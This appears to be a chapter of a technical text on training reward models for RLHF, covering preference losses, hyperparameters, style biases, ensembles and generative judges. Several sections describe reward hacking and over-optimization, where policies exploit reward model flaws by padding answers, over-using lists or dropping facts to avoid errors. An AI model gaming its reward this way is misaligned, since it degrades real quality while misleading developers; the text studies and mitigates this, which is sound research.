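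Rankings raise the question of how to handle many pairs from one prompt. Nine ranked responses make 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. Ouyang and colleagues, whose InstructGPT reward model overfit when they shuffled such pairs into the data, put all the pairs for one prompt in the same batch and averaged their losses:

L = −(1 / number of pairs) · Σ log σ(r_c − r_r)

Each prompt then contributes one update of ordinary size, however many responses it has. This also saves computation, because the network can score each of the nine responses once instead of processing 72 responses in 36 pairs.

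The Plackett-Luce model treats the ranking as a single observation. It imagines a labeler who picks the best response from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With the responses numbered from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

P = Π_k [ e^r_k / (e^r_k + e^r_(k+1) + … + e^r_K) ]

and the loss is −log P. For three responses scored 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5, the best has a 61% chance of being picked from all three, and the next has a 71% chance against the remaining one, so the probability of the full ranking is about 44%. With two responses the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. The developers of the open Starling models used this loss. It avoids treating overlapping pairs as independent evidence, but it also takes the bottom of the ranking as seriously as the top, and a labeler may have ordered the worst responses with little care.

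### Losses for right and wrong answers

Where answers are correct or incorrect, a reward model can learn from each response separately. An outcome reward model predicts the probability p that a solution is correct and minimizes the cross-entropy

L = −[ c · log p + (1 − c) · log(1 − p) ]

where c is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. In the version that the RLHF Book treats as standard, the network makes this prediction at every token, and training averages the loss over the whole solution. Each token gets the same label, so a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning counts as correct from beginning to end.

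Process reward models use labels for individual steps. The loss has the same form, with a separate label and prediction for each step, and some versions add a neutral class between correct and incorrect. A person or program must check every step, which takes more work than checking only the answer. The developer also has to decide how to combine the step scores. If four steps have probabilities of being correct of 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.90, their average is 0.76 and their minimum is 0.30. The minimum is the better score if one bad step ruins the solution.

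Because these labels are absolute, the predicted probabilities can be compared across prompts, at least to the extent that the model is well calibrated. Training also doesn't require pairs of responses. The name is sometimes used loosely, but a model trained on the difference between the scores of a correct solution and an incorrect one is still a Bradley-Terry reward model.

An outcome reward model also closely resembles a value function, which algorithms such as PPO train alongside the policy to predict how much reward remains. Both can use the same kind of network, with a head that outputs one number per token. But the outcome reward model learns from fixed labels, as a classifier does, while a value function normally learns from responses that the current policy has just written, so its targets change whenever the policy does.

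### Predicting a distribution of ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. The language model's own probabilities for the rating tokens supply these numbers, so the method needs no extra head. The chance that the chosen response wins is the chance that its rating is higher:

P = Σ_s p_c(s) · [ sum of p_r(t) for all ratings t below s ]

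Suppose the scale has three ratings. The chosen response has probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, from lowest to highest, and the rejected one has 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The chosen response gets the higher rating with probability 0.57, the rejected one with probability 0.13, and they tie with probability 0.30. Training raises the probability that the chosen response gets the higher rating. The paper shows that Bradley-Terry is a special case in which each response's quality follows a bell-like curve of fixed shape, called a Gumbel distribution.

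A distribution can also represent disagreement among annotators, which a single score cannot. If half of them love an answer and half dislike it, the model can put probability at both ends of the scale. The researchers used labels of good, normal and bad on some responses to tie each part of the scale to an absolute level of quality.

The best of these models, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 74.2 on four benchmarks, compared with 68.6 for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model from DeepSeek. The models had different base networks, so the loss may account for only part of the gap. Adding the quality labels changed the average by less than a point at every size, and lowered it slightly at three of the four sizes. The labels are mainly used to make scores comparable across prompts, which a ranking benchmark does not test.

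### When preserving the order is enough

Sun and colleagues ask why Bradley-Terry should work for reward models. The website Arena uses it to rank chatbots, and the data they cite covers 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot. But in a typical reward model dataset, each response appears in one comparison, which is far too few to estimate a separate strength for each response, so the network has to predict strength from the text. The researchers prove that, under certain smoothness conditions and with enough comparisons, a simple network trained this way recovers the true score differences.

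The proof assumes that every response has a fixed true value, and that each annotator perceives this value with some personal bias and picks the response that seems better. The logistic formula holds only if the difference between an annotator's biases on the two responses follows a logistic distribution. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is a slightly different formula, the Thurstone model. The two formulas produce such similar curves that the choice between them is unlikely to matter much.

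Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley-Terry formula is more than developers need. A reward model used to pick the best response only has to rank responses correctly, and any increasing transformation of the true score does that. They propose splitting each pair into two examples, one labeled "chosen" and one labeled "rejected," and training any off-the-shelf classifier on them. The classifier's raw output serves as the score. It estimates how likely a response is to beat a typical alternative, without using the response it was paired with. The researchers compared this approach with Bradley-Terry in more than 12,000 training runs, covering six language models, two datasets and six levels of label noise, and concluded that it was a workable and more flexible alternative.

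The argument holds for best-of-N sampling, because only the top-ranked response matters. It is weaker for policy optimization, which works with average scores. For example, a policy whose answers have a true quality of 0 half the time and 3 half the time averages 1.5, which is better than a policy whose answers always have a quality of 1. A reward model that scores qualities of 0, 1 and 3 as 0, 1 and 1.5 keeps them in order but gives the first policy an average of only 0.75, below the second policy's 1. Without a KL penalty, both scales still favor the same final policy, one that always writes the best answer. With the penalty, the policy remains a mixture of better and worse answers, and the scale affects the mixture.

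The researchers also see no theoretical reason to compare only answers to the same prompt. Labelers make fewer mistakes when two answers differ more in quality, and answers to different prompts usually differ more. In their simplified model, roughly tripling the spread in quality raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 84%. Comparing answers across prompts would also help put scores on a common scale. But it is hard to say what it means for a good poem to be better than a good tax answer, and these labels could teach the reward model which prompts are easy, which doesn't help the policy because it does not choose its prompts.

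A model that gives each response a single score cannot represent circular preferences, whether it is trained with Bradley-Terry or as a classifier. Suppose a third of labelers rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each labeler is consistent, yet two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts even odds for every pair. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* addresses this by representing each response as a vector instead of a number. A network that reads two responses together can also represent such cycles, but ranking 16 responses that way takes 120 comparisons, while a scoring model needs only 16 scores. The choice depends more on how often circular preferences arise in real data than on whether they are possible.

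### Base model and training data

Once the loss is chosen, most of the other choices are the usual ones in supervised training. Malik and colleagues trained 120 Bradley-Terry reward models with different base models, data and settings, and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four.

They used two sets of preference pairs. The Tülu set has about 270,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4o. The Skywork set has about 80,000 pairs, selected from public datasets to produce reward models that do well on existing benchmarks. The table shows the best result for three of the base models with each set alone and with both combined.

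| Base model | Training data | Average | Math | Factuality | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 63.5 | 62.3 | 74.3 | 81.1 | 71.3 |
| | Skywork | 66.7 | 60.7 | 62.9 | 88.0 | 93.7 |
| | Both | 68.2 | 57.9 | 73.3 | 89.8 | 88.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu | 69.4 | 63.9 | 75.4 | 86.7 | 76.2 |
| | Skywork | 70.5 | 66.7 | 62.5 | 92.0 | 92.3 |
| | Both | 72.8 | 61.7 | 74.3 | 89.6 | 90.7 |
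| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tülu | 63.7 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 78.4 | 76.0 |
| | Skywork | 64.5 | 71.6 | 60.6 | 83.6 | 83.4 |
| | Both | 73.3 | 71.6 | 74.7 | 79.8 | 81.4 |

The Skywork data consistently improved safety and focus, the ability to recognize answers that stay on topic. The Tülu data improved factuality by around 10 points. Using both sets gave the best average for every base model that the researchers tried with each option. Some of that gain may come from more data, since training on only part of either set worsened the results.

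Math scores depended more on the base model. Trained on both datasets together, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 71.6, ahead of a Llama model ten times its size at 69.9. Qwen's language models are strong in math, so the reward model probably inherited that skill. The math section has only 183 prompts, which gives each score a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the lead over the large Llama model could be chance. But Qwen also led the other small models when trained on either dataset alone.

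The base model's earlier training also mattered. With both datasets, a reward model built on the raw Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64.9. Starting from Tülu 3 8B SFT, a supervised fine-tuned version of the same model, raised the average to 68.2, and starting from Meta's Instruct version raised it to 72.8. That was slightly higher than the 72.2 of a reward model built on the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model. A developer with limited computing power may therefore gain more from trying several small base models than from moving to a large one.

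### Learning rate, epochs and seeds

The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and an epoch is one full pass through the data. Reward model developers usually train for a single epoch to avoid overfitting, according to the RLHF Book. Malik and colleagues tested this practice by training for up to three epochs. The table gives the average scores.

| Base model and data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
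|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu, Tülu data | 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tülu, Tülu data | 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tülu, Tülu data | 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tülu, Skywork data | 0.000003 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen, Tülu data | 0.000003 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

A second epoch helped at the two lower learning rates, and a third added nothing. At the highest rate, every additional epoch made the model worse. The right number of epochs therefore depends on the learning rate, and a developer who tested a second epoch only at the highest rate would have missed its benefit at the lower ones.

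The researchers also looked at the best reward model for each of 18 combinations of base model and data. Eight of these had trained for two epochs and ten for one, which is evidence against a strict limit of one epoch but hardly supports two as a new rule. They also picked each best model by its score on the same benchmark, which favors runs that scored well by chance.

The random seed, which sets the order of the data and the starting weights of the head, can change a score by about a point. Two runs in the RewardBench 2 experiments with the same listed base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs scored 60.0 and 59.1. Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained the same 9-billion-parameter reward model with five seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.8 points on RewardBench 2, so two runs that differ only in seed would typically score about a point apart. The second epoch's gain of 3.5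 points for the Tülu model is probably real, but the 0.3 points for Qwen could easily be noise. Five seeds for each setting would be barely enough to detect a difference of one point.

Settings also transfer poorly between models. Wang and colleagues always trained for one epoch, with batches of 64 or 128 pairs, but used a learning rate of 0.000002 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.00001 for Llama 3.1 8B, five times as high. A short search over learning rates is usually worthwhile for a new base model.

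### When the loss falls and the model gets worse

The usual sign of overfitting is a training loss that keeps falling while the loss on held-out pairs starts to rise. The Bradley-Terry loss encourages overfitting because the model can always reduce it a little further by widening the gap between the two scores in a pair it already ranks correctly. On a second pass through the data, the model can also memorize individual labels, including the wrong ones.

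Held-out loss can get worse while held-out accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model ranks 70% of test pairs correctly. If the score gap in every pair is about 0.85, the model in effect assigns a 70% probability to each of its rankings, and its average loss is 0.61. If further training widens every gap to 4 without changing any ranking, accuracy stays at 70%, but the implied probability rises to 98% and the average loss doubles to 1.22, worse than the 0.69 it would get by assigning 50% to every pair. The increase comes from the 30% of pairs the model ranks incorrectly, each of which now has a loss of about 4.

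This would not affect best-of-N sampling, since the order of the scores stays the same. In policy optimization that does not rescale the scores, it would make the differences in reward much larger, including those that favor the wrong response. It therefore makes sense to track both accuracy and the loss, and to stop training when accuracy levels off and the loss starts to climb. In the worst runs by Malik and colleagues, which used the highest learning rate, accuracy also fell with every epoch.

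### Length and style shortcuts

A reward model can also fail while both curves look healthy. In open preference datasets, the longer response is the chosen one 56% to 63% of the time, according to earlier work cited by Wang and colleagues, so always picking the longer response beats chance on both training and held-out pairs. Although this imbalance is mild, the scores of reward models in that earlier work correlated strongly with length. One likely reason is that length is easy to detect and gives a small clue on almost every pair, while spotting a factual error takes knowledge and helps with only one pair.

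Two quick checks can reveal the problem. The developer can fit a logistic regression on the difference in length alone and see how much of the reward model's accuracy it reproduces, or measure how strongly scores correlate with length among answers to the same prompt. Neither check proves a shortcut, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more. Proving one requires test pairs in which the less correct answer has the style the model is suspected of favoring.

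RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, provides such pairs by rewriting correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. The correct answer is more elaborate than the incorrect one in Easy pairs, matches its style in Normal pairs, and is less elaborate in Hard pairs. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three. The one that Wang and colleagues trained on the Skywork data, starting from Gemma 2 9B, scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard, where random guessing would score 50%.

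*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2026) reports that leading methods for stopping policies from exploiting a reward model's flaws perform poorly when the test data differ from the training data, so good results on familiar data may not carry over to new data.

### Reweighting pairs to reduce style bias

In a September 2026 study, Wang and colleagues tried to remove the style bias without collecting new data. Like Driss and colleagues, they gave each training pair its own weight, but calculated the weights differently. They sampled 400 slightly altered versions of the biased reward model that still fit the training data reasonably well. For each version, they recorded the loss on every training pair and on the Easy, Normal and Hard parts of RM-Bench.

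If the loss on a training pair tends to fall in the same versions where the Hard loss falls, then giving that pair more weight should improve the model on Hard. The researchers used these correlations to estimate the effect of each of 74,508 pairs. They set a target that raised the Easy loss, lowered the Hard loss and lowered the Normal loss somewhat less, then solved for the smallest change in weights that would achieve it. About 5% of pairs got negative weights, so the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs. They then trained a new reward model on the reweighted data.

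Averaged over five seeds, accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points to 56.6%, while accuracy on Easy fell by 14.0 points to 73.6%. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench barely changed, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points. The new model therefore relied less on style but was no more accurate overall. Most of the change came from chat, where Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% and the gap between Easy and Hard disappeared. For code, Hard accuracy stayed at 29%.

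The method also reduced accuracy on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Easy accuracy on these dropped from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. These pairs train a reward model to prefer a real answer to a needless refusal, but they also favor length, and the method had cut their average weight to 0.27. When the researchers reset those weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on Hard remained.

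A more detailed target, with separate goals for five types of prompt, avoided most of this damage and raised overall RM-Bench accuracy by 1.7 points. But it raised Hard accuracy by less, 10.2 points, and lowered the model's RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points. Weighting pairs by length alone did much worse than either version. It overcorrected so much that the model scored higher on Hard than on Easy, and the RewardBench 2 score fell further.

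Calculating the weights took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, but other models could reuse them. The same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and by 13.6 on a 27-billion-parameter one. The gain on Llama 3.1 8B was only 2.8 points, so the weights seem partly specific to one family of models.

The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result, so some of the improvement may be specific to that benchmark. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, although they also consulted it when choosing their settings. They did not train a policy with the new reward model, so it is not known whether the policy would pad its answers less.

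Better data can improve accuracy much more than reweighting can. Skywork-Reward-V2, the 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 26 million cleaned pairs, scored 97.0% on Easy, 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard, improving on all three with no tradeoff between them. A team that cannot afford a dataset that large can use reweighting to reduce a known bias, provided that someone checks which pairs it down-weights.

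## Combining several reward models

Changing only the random seed moves a reward model's benchmark score by about a point, but two models that differ only in seed can disagree much more about an unusual response. This disagreement is useful during policy optimization because if one model mistakenly gives a bad response a high score, the others may not. Combining the scores of a group of models, called an ensemble, makes such a mistake harder for the policy to exploit. Christiano and colleagues averaged several reward models in 2017, and interest in ensembles grew once researchers could measure over-optimization.

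### Over-optimization against a gold reward model

To detect over-optimization, a researcher has to compare the reward model's score with true quality at many points during optimization. Paying people to judge quality each time would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead of human judges.

This gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as chosen. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, with either best-of-N sampling or PPO, and tracked the gold score. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then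 fell.

They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. For best-of-N sampling the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 samples. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α describes how fast quality improves at the start, and β how fast the proxy's errors cancel the improvement. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2 (invented values), the peak would come at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples, and drawing more would make the chosen answers worse. Halving β would double the gain at the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

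Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times instead of once did not change the gold score, but a single pass over four times as much data raised it substantially. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, since the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their settings.

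Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, a proxy may have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and the policy then writes answers so long that this is no longer true. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of any gain in the proxy's score is real, so true quality still rises with the proxy's score.

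The same rise and fall in quality appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

### How much optimization the data can support

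Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves change with the amount of preference data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They treat the true quality of each possible response as a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and assume that a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt.

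Two things then limit the gain. A policy with a KL divergence of K from its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K). The data set the other limit, because M comparisons carry information about at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The best of n random draws is on average about σ√(2 log n) above the mean. Together, and ignoring small constants, this gives

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min(K, log(pM)) )

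The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons raise it by about 2.3, which in best-of-N sampling means drawing about ten times as many samples. The formula gives the best gain the data allow, so it levels off where a policy optimized against a real proxy may start to get worse.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled between 600 and 300,000 pairs, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The two logarithmic rules therefore fitted almost equally well. The square-root rule also fitted well when noise reversed about a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-N sampling and a mathematical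 reweighting of sampled responses. They did not train policies, so for now the rule is better evidence of how slowly the KL budget should grow than of what it should be in a PPO run.

### Three ways to combine scores

An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. The simplest way to vary the members is to train each with a different random seed. Developers can also give each member a different random sample of the comparisons or a different learning rate. Starting each member from a separately pretrained language model takes the most compute.

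Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn the members' scores into one reward. The developer can take the mean, take the minimum, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the mean:

reward = mean − λ · variance

Suppose three reward models score response A at 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, and response B at 4.5, 1.0 and 1.1. The variance is 0.007 for A and 2.65 for B.

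| Rule | Response A | Response B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.20 | B |
| Minimum | 1.90 | 1.00 | A |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 2.00 | 1.94 | A |

B has the higher mean only because of one score. That score might be an error, or it might reflect something real that the other models did not detect. Taking the minimum always discards the score as if it were an error. With the variance penalty, B wins if λ is below about 0.076.

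Taking the minimum also requires all members to use the same offset for a prompt, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not ensure. If the third model scored every answer to this prompt 5 points lower, it would always supply the minimum and the other two would have no influence. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) by adding a small multiple of (r_c + r_r)² to the loss, which pulls the chosen and rejected scores in each pair toward opposite sides of zero. The mean doesn't need this correction when it is only used to rank answers to one prompt.

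A 2026 derivation connects the three rules. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from the worst plausible distribution of rewards and arrive at

reward = −τ · log( average of e^(−rᵢ/τ) )

where rᵢ is the score from member i and τ controls the degree of caution. A very large τ gives the mean, and a τ close to zero gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the result is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2τ). For response B, a τ of 1 gives a reward of 1.44, but the corresponding variance penalty gives 0.88, lower than the score from any of the three models. The variance penalty can therefore be too harsh when one score is far from the rest.

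Hahami and colleagues suggest setting τ equal to the strength of the KL penalty, which would leave one fewer value to tune. With a KL penalty of 0.01, λ would be 50. Coste and colleagues got their best results for best-of-N sampling with a λ of 0.5. The methods and score scales differ, but a gap that large suggests caution about the theoretical value. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. With five models, the estimate's typical error is about 71%, and reducing it to 10% would take about 200.

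### What ensembles gained with noisy labels

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's design with open models. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters and the policy had 1.4 billion. Each ensemble had five reward models, which were trained on the same responses to 46,000 prompts and differed only in their random seeds. In one condition, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate the disagreement common among human annotators.

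With 44-million-parameter reward models and best-of-N sampling of up to 12,500 responses, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all beat the average single model. They improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The gold score did not decline under the minimum or the variance penalty with either kind of label. Under the mean, it eventually declined when the labels were noisy, because one member's large error can still raise the average.

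Over-optimization was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing its variance reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss in the final gold score. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, twenty times as large, and the policy then improved much less. An ensemble can therefore let a developer use a smaller KL penalty and keep more of the improvement from training.

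Larger reward models or more data improved results beyond the gains from the ensemble. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses the same setup with single reward models, also finds that best-of-N sampling fails more clearly with 25% label noise and with less training data. In some cases the gold score fell from the start, so even a small N would have done harm.

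These experiments test an ensemble under favorable conditions because the researchers reversed labels at random. A bias shared by human labelers would skew the scores of all five members in the same direction.

### Sharing a network or averaging weights

Five separate reward models take five times the memory and computation of one. The underlying language model accounts for most of this, so Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, used a single language model with three linear heads. Each head starts from different random weights and produces its own score, and the reward is the minimum of the three scores.

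One experiment compared three heads on a shared network with a single reward model and with three full models, using a 1.3-billion-parameter network and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. The single model led to over-optimization. The three heads reached about the same gold scores as the three full models and needed one epoch of training, while each full model had three. But the heads read the same hidden state, so if the network fails to represent a factual error, none of them can detect it. A compromise is to give each member its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added throughout the network. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), earlier work found such ensembles more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads.

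Another approach is to merge the reward models into one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) trains several reward models from the same pretrained network, then averages their weights. Scoring a response then takes no more compute than with one reward model. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally produces a useless model, but models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network stay similar enough for the average to work. The training runs differed in data order, learning rate and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), and some also started from different checkpoints of supervised fine-tuning.

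Averaging the weights of several reward models can suppress noise better than averaging their scores. In a simplified model, Ramé and colleagues show that a feature learned in a share p of the runs is scaled by p when the scores are averaged, but by p² when the network weights are. Suppose 90% of runs learn a real sign of quality and 20% learn some quirk of the mislabeled pairs. Averaging the scores scales these features by 0.9 and 0.2, while averaging the network weights scales them by 0.81 and 0.04. Neither method reduces a preference for length that every run learns, because p is then 1.

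The experiments used summaries of Reddit posts, with labels from a large language model. When the researchers reversed 25% of the training labels, averaging the weights of two reward models produced a model that reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble of the same two, and was more accurate on summaries from new policies. In reinforcement learning, a policy trained with the weight average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single model. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the decline in the policy's quality but did not raise its peak, perhaps because the four extra models were less accurate.

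The language model that judged these comparisons had also labeled the training data, so any bias in that model counted as quality. To save computation, Ramé and colleagues gave the ordinary ensemble only two members, which makes the comparison with six or ten averaged models less informative. Even so, averaging two models' weights did better than averaging their scores. Merging models removes the disagreement between ensemble members, which a developer needs to apply a variance penalty or pick out uncertain responses for people to check.

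### Errors that every member shares

If several reward models would all make the same mistake, their agreement does not show that a response is good. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining five language models from scratch at each of three sizes. The five models at each size differed only in their random seeds, which also determined which sample of the pretraining text each one saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size.

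The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data but often disagreed about which of a policy's responses was best. When each model picked the best of 16 responses, two models from different pretraining runs picked different ones more than half the time, both for summaries and for help in conversation. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more, including on responses that models from other runs scored much lower. Part of their agreement therefore came from shared pretraining rather than response quality.

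The researchers used best-of-N sampling to choose summaries and measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy. With the largest reward models, the rate was 85.3% for an average single model, 87.3% when they averaged the scores of five models from one pretraining run, and 90% when the five models came from different runs. In reinforcement learning, ensembles of models from different runs also showed the fewest declines in quality. The rule for combining scores mattered less than it had for Coste and colleagues. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall.

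Even when the reward models in an ensemble came from different pretraining runs, they shared some failures. About 8% of the helpful responses in the preference data were lists, with little difference between chosen and rejected responses. After reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's responses were lists. On the summarization task, the policy's summaries became twice as long and copied more from the original text. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with little information contains few errors.

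No rule for combining scores can catch errors like these. If a padded response C scored 3.0, 3.1 and 2.9 in the earlier example, it would beat both A and B on the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to show uncertainty about close decisions but underestimate it for responses far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same way. Policy optimization moves the policy toward these responses.

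Most developers can't afford five pretraining runs, but they can build their reward models from openly released models of different families, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. This should make the reward models more varied, though it won't remove any bias in the preference labels they all learn from.

### Estimating uncertainty with one model

Recent work tries to estimate uncertainty without training several full models. For instance, a Bayesian linear head replaces the single set of weights with a probability distribution over weights. Its uncertainty is large when a response's hidden state differs from the training pairs in directions those pairs rarely covered. The estimate therefore depends on distance from the training data rather than disagreement between similar models, which comes closer to what Eisenstein and colleagues found missing.

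*RewardUQ* (2026) compares the Bayesian head with ensembles of small heads, ensembles of LoRA adapters, and repeated scoring with random dropout. A prediction counts as confident when the plausible ranges of the two responses' scores do not overlap. The evaluation rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. The Bayesian head did best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small heads on one of the three training datasets. The starting network and its size mattered more than the method. The Bayesian head and the ensemble of small heads, which both leave the underlying network unchanged, worked much better on Skywork-Reward-V2 than on a general language model.

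The comparison did not include reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether better uncertainty estimates protect a policy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses uncertainty estimates in GRPO. Its reward model predicts several quantiles of the reward distribution instead of a single score. The median serves as the reward, and the width of a calibrated interval indicates how reliable it is. Guarantees for such intervals normally require new responses to resemble the ones used for calibration, which becomes less true as the policy changes.

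### When an ensemble is worth its cost

An ensemble is most useful when optimization is heavy and the labels are noisy or few. It helps little when drawing four samples per prompt from a policy close to the training data. A long PPO run with a weak KL penalty gives the policy far more opportunity to find a single reward model's errors.

The main alternative is a single larger reward model. Coste and colleagues argued that training several small models costs less than pretraining a bigger one, but that argument was stronger when fewer open models were available. The Qwen 3 models used in *RewardUQ* range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, so many developers can now choose a larger base model without pretraining it themselves. None of these experiments directly compares five small models with one model that costs the same to run.

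Weight averaging is often the method that takes the least extra compute to try, because a search over learning rates already produces several models from the same base. Keeping the models separate makes more sense when the developer will use their disagreement, for example to decide which responses people should label next. If the models are known to share a bias toward length or lists, the money is better spent on the preference data.

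An ensemble also needs an outside check. Eisenstein and colleagues first evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. When they switched to a language model not trained on that data, they found more reward hacking. A developer can likewise score samples from the policy with an independent judge throughout training, and track simple statistics such as average length and the share of answers formatted as lists.

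## Reward models that write out their judgment

A generative reward model is a language model that checks a policy's answers during training and supplies the reward. Writing an assessment first lets the model check a calculation or count words before it reaches a verdict, and developers can read what it wrote. However, this takes far more computation than using a scalar head, and the written reasons may have little to do with the verdict.

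### From a prompt to a score

The judge's prompt contains the user's request, the responses and instructions for judging. A pointwise judge scores each response, while a pairwise judge compares two responses and picks the better one. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepSeek-GRM, a pointwise judge that can read several responses together. It writes principles suited to the request, then a critique of the responses, then a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each one. A short program extracts the scores from the text.

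For the question about why the sky is blue, such a judge might write that the answer should be correct and that a six-year-old should be able to follow it. It might then note the equation in response B and give A an 8 and B a 5. A second sample from the same judge could give 7 and 6. DeepSeek-GRM adds up the scores from all samples, so four judgments give each response a total between 4 and 40, a finer scale than 1 to 10. With a pairwise judge, the developer takes a majority vote or uses the probability the model assigns to its verdict, which turns a single choice into a graded score.

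Sampling more judgments helps, but the benefit shrinks quickly. DeepSeek-GRM averaged 67.9 on four test sets with one sampled judgment, 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. If a judge were right 70% of the time and its errors were independent, a majority of nine judgments would be right 90% of the time. Samples from one network evidently repeat many of the same mistakes, as do ensemble members that share their pretraining. Training a scalar model to predict which judgments were correct, and counting only the half it rated highest, raised the average with 32 samples to 72.8.

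### Cost, ties and position bias

A reward model with a scalar head scores a response in one pass through the prompt and response, without generating text. The judges that Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained in *J1* generate about 300 to 500 tokens per judgment, one at a time. If each step of policy optimization samples 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, scoring all 8,000 responses takes 3.2 million tokens at 400 tokens per judgment. Eight votes per response would raise this to 25.6 million. The votes can run in parallel, so they need more hardware but not necessarily more time.

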